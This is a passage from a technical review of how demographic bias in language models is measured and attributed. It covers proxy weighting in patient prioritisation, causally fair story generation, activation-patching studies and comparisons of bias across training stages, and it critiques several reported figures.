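A third standard is how much a model should rely on a piece of information, given how well it predicts the outcome. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, applied this standard to four recent models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.7-max and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model read descriptions of two simulated patients and chose which to prioritize. Some fields in the descriptions were proxies, meaning their values differed between two groups that the prompt never mentioned.

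Wu and Xiao replaced one patient's proxy values with those the patient would have had in the other group, and measured how much the probability of choosing that patient changed. Because they had written the rule that determined each patient's risk, they could calculate exactly how much this probability should have changed. They also fitted a Bayesian linear regression to the same 80 example patients that the language models saw.

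When the proxies carried no information about risk, the correct change was zero. The regression's average change was also zero, but the language models' choices shifted by 21 to 29 points. As Wu and Xiao made the proxies more predictive, the regression's reliance on them rose from zero to 23 points, while the language models' reliance hardly changed. DeepSeek's was 24 points when the proxies were useless and 21 when the regression's was 23. Auditors who looked only at the size of the effect would have treated these two DeepSeek results alike, although the first was almost entirely unwarranted and the second was about right.

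Part of the unwarranted reliance came from how the prompt displayed the values. For Qwen, useless proxies shifted choices by 27 points when their values appeared as "level 1" to "level 4", but by 10 points when the same categories had arbitrary two-letter codes. The difference was smaller for the other three models and not statistically significant for DeepSeek. The same problem could affect replacement analysis, because income brackets are also ordered and differ between groups. A model might respond to the order of the brackets regardless of what it has learned about income and marijuana use, and the outcome step would include that response.

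Wu and Xiao have an exact reference only because they created the patients. For real patients, they had to estimate the rule from hospital records, and the estimated rule predicted readmission only slightly better than chance. They then gave Medicaid patients extra weight in the rule so that switching a patient from private insurance to Medicaid should have changed the choice by 10 points, but it changed Sonnet's choice by 40 points.

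This standard suits the outcome step best, since the model receives a person's characteristics at stage 1 and must judge what follows from them. It is harder to apply to the mediator step, where the model generates the characteristics itself. The standard also does not settle what is fair. A hospital could give a patient's neighbourhood exactly the weight that the evidence supports and still treat one group less often, and Wu and Xiao leave open whether that would be lawful or just.

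## Intervention experiments on outputs and activations

An attribution implies a prediction about how a gap would change if someone changed its supposed source. In the worked example on income and illness, correcting only the incomes should lower the gap from 30 to 10 points. If the correction produced a very different gap, the attribution would be wrong.

Replacement analysis already includes the intervention for education and income, since going from stage 2 back to stage 1 puts the real values into the prompt. The outcome step is harder to test. It concerns real people, so it doesn't show how much correcting the outcome mechanism would shrink the gap among the model's own characters. Adding facts to the prompt cannot correct that mechanism, which would require overwriting the model's answers, altering the network's computation or retraining it. Researchers have done all of these, though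 not to test a replacement analysis.

### Overwriting the model's answers

Okanović and colleagues developed causally fair generation, a method in which software selects a character's attributes instead of leaving the choice to the language model. Suppose a user wants a story about an adult that mentions education, income and marijuana use. The software identifies these attributes in the request and fits a statistical model of how they occur together in survey data. The user approves a causal diagram and chooses which effects of race to remove. The software then adjusts the survey population to remove those effects, draws one person's attributes from it and puts them in the prompt as fixed facts for the language model to use in the story.

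The adjustment goes through the attributes in causal order and preserves each person's rank. To remove every effect of race, it adjusts education first, then income, and finally marijuana use. For example, a minority person whose income is at the 30th percentile for minority people of the same age, sex and education receives the 30th-percentile income of White people of the same age and sex whose education matches that person's adjusted education. If the user also wants to remove the spurious effect, the software adjusts age and sex in a similar way.

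The experiments used the same four models, three surveys and artificial population as the group's measurements of unadjusted stories. The researchers wrote the equations through which sex affects education, employment and salary in the artificial population, so they could compute the true effects by simulation. The table shows the average size of the effects on the final outcomes, in percentage points.

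| Effects removed | Effect measured | Original populations | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Direct | 6.8 | 1.3 |
| Indirect | Indirect | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Spurious | Spurious | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| All three | Total gap | 6.6 | 0.5 |

After full removal, the 95 percent interval for the total gap included zero in all 20 tests, five for each of the four models. Four of the five tests concerned the final outcome in each survey and in the artificial population. The fifth reversed the request, so the story had to give a person's sex based on age, education and employment.

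The 20 successes are not independent, because all four models wrote about people drawn from the same fitted populations. In another test with backward requests, the average errors for Qwen3 4B and Gemma 4 31B were identical to two decimal places on all eight measures, as expected if both models passed on the same attributes unchanged. The marijuana test is also easy to pass, because the real gap is only 1.8 points, about as large as its likely margin of error. The interval might include zero even without any removal.

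Removing only some of the paths worked less well. In the artificial population, Okanović and colleagues kept every path from sex to salary that runs through education and tried to remove others, including the direct path and the path through employment alone. The direct effect fell only from 6.7 to 2.3 points. Removing the employment path should have reduced the indirect effect, because in the researchers' equations that path lowers women's salaries, as the paths through education do. In the stories, however, the indirect effect was 7.3 points, slightly more than the true 7.0. The researchers regard this as consistent with keeping the education paths, but the method may have left the employment path in place.

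The method's main limitation for attribution is that it bypasses the model's own mechanisms. Drawing every attribute from an adjusted survey population would remove Gemma's reversed direct effect on marijuana use whether the reversal came from the outcome mechanism or the mediator mechanism. The results show that an analyst can set a gap in advance and measure it again in finished stories, but they can't show that an earlier attribution was right.

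The comparison methods leave more of the choice to the model. One gives it only the request, another also asks it to reason first, and a third adds estimated rates for the requested attributes. When the model had to invent the whole person, those rates were only overall ones, such as the share of adults who smoke marijuana, so the relation between race and marijuana use still came from the model.

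Adding the overall rates reduced the average error in the total gap from 10.3 to 1.7 points for Qwen3 4B and from 5.1 to 1.8 for Qwen3.8 27B. The same change raised the error from 4.1 to 12.4 points for Llama 3 8B and from 8.5 to 9.0 for Gemma 4 31B. Even the improvement for Qwen3 4B was partly luck, because its direct effects were still wrong by 4.8 points on average and its spurious effects by 5.4, and these errors must have largely cancelled out in the total. None of the comparison methods is designed to remove an effect, so the experiments don't show whether asking a model to avoid racial differences would work as well.

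### Replacing activations

An activation is a number that some part of a neural network produces while processing a text. Researchers can read and overwrite these numbers to measure how much of a biased output passes through a particular part. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) introduced this method for language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, where they mainly studied OpenAI's GPT-2.

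In their example, the model gives "she" a probability of 22.4 percent and "he" 3.1 percent after "The nurse said that", so the ratio of "he" to "she" is 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1, about 94 times as high. This change is the total effect. To find how much of it passes through one neuron, the researchers keep "nurse" in the sentence but give the neuron the activation it had in the "man" sentence. The resulting change in the ratio is the neuron's indirect effect. To find the direct effect, they put "man" in the sentence but keep the neuron at its "nurse" activation.

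These are Pearl's definitions, with a neuron as the mediator instead of education or income. A network is easier to study than a population because a researcher can run both versions of a sentence and compute the nested counterfactual directly, without assuming anything about unmeasured factors.

Vig and colleagues also studied attention heads, which pass information between words. The smallest standard GPT-2 has 144 of them. In sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", changing 10 heads to their values for "he" had the same effect as changing all 144. The other heads may still have effects that cancel out, since many of them reduce the total. The heads' separate effects added up to within about 11 percent of their joint effect, so the order of replacement would matter much less here than in the illness example, where the interaction was nearly half of the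 whole change.

In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to eight models that take images as well as text. They showed the models photographs of people at work and asked questions like "Is there a female engineer in the photo?", naming either the person's actual gender or the opposite one. They then reran the question with the wrong gender while moving one layer's activations 40 percent of the way towards their values for the right one. A layer's share is the resulting change in the answer divided by the full difference between the answers to the two questions.

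In most of the models, later language layers had larger shares than earlier ones. The pattern also depended on the prompt. In InstructBLIP 7B, the language layers mattered most when the question named an occupation, and the vision layers mattered most when it did not. The results of an activation study can therefore vary with the prompt, which is the same problem a replacement analysis has when its outcome mechanism changes with the prompt.

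Zhao and colleagues then tested whether a layer's share predicts the effect of a different intervention on that layer. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, they reduced some of the weights in one layer at a time by 30 percent and measured the change in a bias score. The score, initially 0.326, is the average probability of "yes" when the question names the wrong gender.

| Layer | Share of the total effect | Change in the bias score |
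|---|---|---|
| Language, first | 33% | 0.043 |
| Language, middle | 59% | 0.003 |
| Language, last | 65% | 0.182 |
| Vision, first | 34% | 0.183 |
| Vision, middle | 35% | 0.160 |
| Vision, last | 35% | 0.161 |

The middle language layer has the second-largest share, but weakening it changed almost nothing. The paper reports a correlation of 0.33 between a layer's effect and the change in the score, but the published values for the six layers give about −0.18 when the sizes of the effects are used. Six layers are too few for either figure to mean much, but there is no sign that the shares predict the results.

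The changes in the score are hard to interpret. The paper counts them as reductions in bias, but its formula subtracts the earlier score from the later one, so a positive number should mean an increase. Zhao and colleagues also warn that weakening the vision layers may damage the model's ability to process images and make it answer "no" by default. Their test would need to measure ordinary accuracy as well to distinguish a reduction in bias from a loss of ability.

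The shares in the table also add up to far more than 100 percent. Information about gender passes through one layer after another, and changing it at any of them can change the answer. A large share therefore doesn't mean the bias originates in that layer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that their method shows where replacement changes the output, but not how the bias arises.

The mechanisms that replacement analysis compares are distributions of people's attributes, and even a perfect map of the layers would not identify them. Each layer helps produce every word of a story, so the same layer may influence a character's income in one sentence and marijuana use in the next, and the incomes in the stories may depend on dozens of layers. No published study appears to have replaced activations and then recomputed the direct, indirect and spurious effects at each stage.

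### Changing the patients in a story

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, came closest to connecting activations with a population. They asked OLMo 7B Instruct, an open model, for short descriptions of patients with a given disease. In the model's descriptions, 98 percent of patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, were women, compared with about 64 percent of actual patients in the United States. For multiple sclerosis, the figures were 94 and 76 percent.

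The researchers then took the activations at the word "Male" in "The patient is Male" and inserted them at the name of the disease, in one middle layer. At double strength, this made every patient in the model's output male. Inserting activations in a single layer had less effect on race, and changing several neighbouring layers together worked better.

The experiment shows that a small part of the network can control the sex of the people in the stories, but it does not correct the distribution, since a population of only men is no more realistic than one with almost no men. The requests also specified the disease and left the model to choose the sex, whereas Plečko's analysis requires sex to come before disease in the causal order.

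A second experiment by Ahsan and colleagues is closer to replacement analysis. They took hospital summaries of 1,000 women with anxiety, removed the words that indicated gender, and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. The model predicted a risk 3.5 percentage points more often with the activation for "Female" inserted than with the one for "Male", and 8.3 points more often with the activation for Black patients than with the one for White patients. Both differences are averages over four prompts, and they varied considerably between prompts. Stating the group in the prompt gave differences of 3.6 points for gender and 4.3 for race.

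Each summary stayed the same while the group changed, so the difference is a direct effect under the model's outcome mechanism, much as at stage 1. To judge the size of that effect, we would need a baseline for how much more common depression is among women than among men with the same hospital record. We can't get this from the higher overall rate of depression diagnoses among women in the United States. The inserted activation also changes the network's representation of the patient's group, which corresponds to changing X. Testing an attribution to the outcome mechanism would require changing the rule that connects group with depression while keeping the patient's group the same.

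### Comparing training stages

Comparing saved versions of a model can distinguish what it learned from its pretraining text from what later training added, which replacement analysis cannot do because it examines only the finished model. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) compares versions of OLMo 3 7B, whose developer has published the training data and the version after each stage. The developer first trained the base model only to predict text, then trained it on example answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on tasks whose results can be checked automatically.

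Each version of the model wrote stories about a person with a given occupation and education level, and a classifier determined the character's gender. Across 9,600 stories covering 15 occupations, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after the first of these stages as in the base model, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. For an occupation in which half the base model's characters were women, the share would rise to 70, 73 and 76 percent after the three stages. Compared with US labour statistics, women were overrepresented in all but the most male-dominated occupations, and later training widened the difference.

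Part of the largest increase, from the base model to the first trained version, may come from a difference in prompts. A base model doesn't follow instructions, so Gadhia and colleagues had it continue a first-person description, whereas they instructed the later versions to write a story. The three later versions received the same prompts, but the intervals for their odds overlap widely, so the later increases could be due to chance.

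The result still helps to show what a change in training would look like in a replacement analysis. If a model's characters follow a single joint distribution, Bayes' rule gives

odds of a woman in an occupation = (women ÷ men among all characters) × (share of women in the occupation ÷ share of men in it)

The first factor belongs to the covariate mechanism and the second to the mediator mechanism. If later training only made more of the characters women, the odds that a character is a woman would rise by the same factor in every occupation. With a factor of 3.14, women would go from 9 to 24 percent of carpenters and from 80 to 93 percent of teachers, although women would be no more likely than before to become carpenters. A replacement analysis would not detect this change, because group sizes alone don't affect the gap.

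Gadhia and colleagues found a similar pattern, with more women overall but much the same occupational stereotypes as in the base model. However, their regression assumes the same factor for every occupation, so it cannot show whether the second factor changed too.

They also searched the example answers used in the first of the later training stages for an explanation of the increase in female characters. Words for women were only 7.7 percent more common than words for men, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men, so neither count explains the increase. Simple counts can therefore be a poor guide to what a model learns from its training data, even when researchers have all the data.

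A model's network may change less between versions than the stories it writes. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) followed the neurons associated with social bias through eight later versions of OLMo 3 7B and found that their distribution over the layers hardly changed. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), which studied models that process images, found that some models associated florists and nurses with women internally but described them as men when forced to choose. The asymmetry existed in the base models, and later training amplified it. Evidence that a network still encodes an association does not show how often the association appears in its output.

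*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines pretraining by testing more than 780 saved versions of several models. Its bias score is the share of sentence pairs in which a model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence than to a matching one that contradicts the stereotype. In OLMo 2 1B, the score rose most sharply in the first 7 percent of pretraining and then changed little. The model also tended to favour stereotypes whose words occurred together unusually often in the pretraining text.

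Yahia and colleagues also used activations to study the effects of training. They disrupted the word for a group, such as "Italy" in a sentence about lazy or diligent people, which weakened the model's preference for the stereotype. They then restored activations from an undisturbed run. In three model families, activations from the base model restored the preference in the further-trained model about as well as that model's own activations did. Later training therefore seems to have left the internal basis of these preferences largely intact.

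This is consistent with the large shift in OLMo 3's stories, because a preference between two sentences can stay the same while the overall share of female characters rises, just as the second factor in Bayes' rule can stay the same while the first grows. For the same reason, a stable stereotype score doesn't rule out changes in the covariate mechanism. Nobody appears to have run the stages of a replacement analysis on successive versions of one model, which would show which mechanisms each kind of training changes.

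The clearest way to test whether pretraining data is a source of group disparities is to change the data and retrain. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models trained the same way on different data. Leaving out Reddit text brought gender scores closer to neutral on both benchmarks but moved race scores in opposite directions. A model trained on a mix of two text collections scored 63.5 percent on one benchmark, while models trained on each collection alone scored 61.0 and 61.9 percent.

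Chance may explain some of these differences. Ten smaller models that differed only in their random seed had scores with a standard deviation of 0.8 points on the same benchmark. Scores for some individual biases varied much more than the overall score. On the other benchmark, the score for stereotypes about physical appearance ranged over 19 points, while the overall score ranged over 4. A difference between two models trained on different data is therefore weak evidence that the data caused it, unless the researchers train each model several times.
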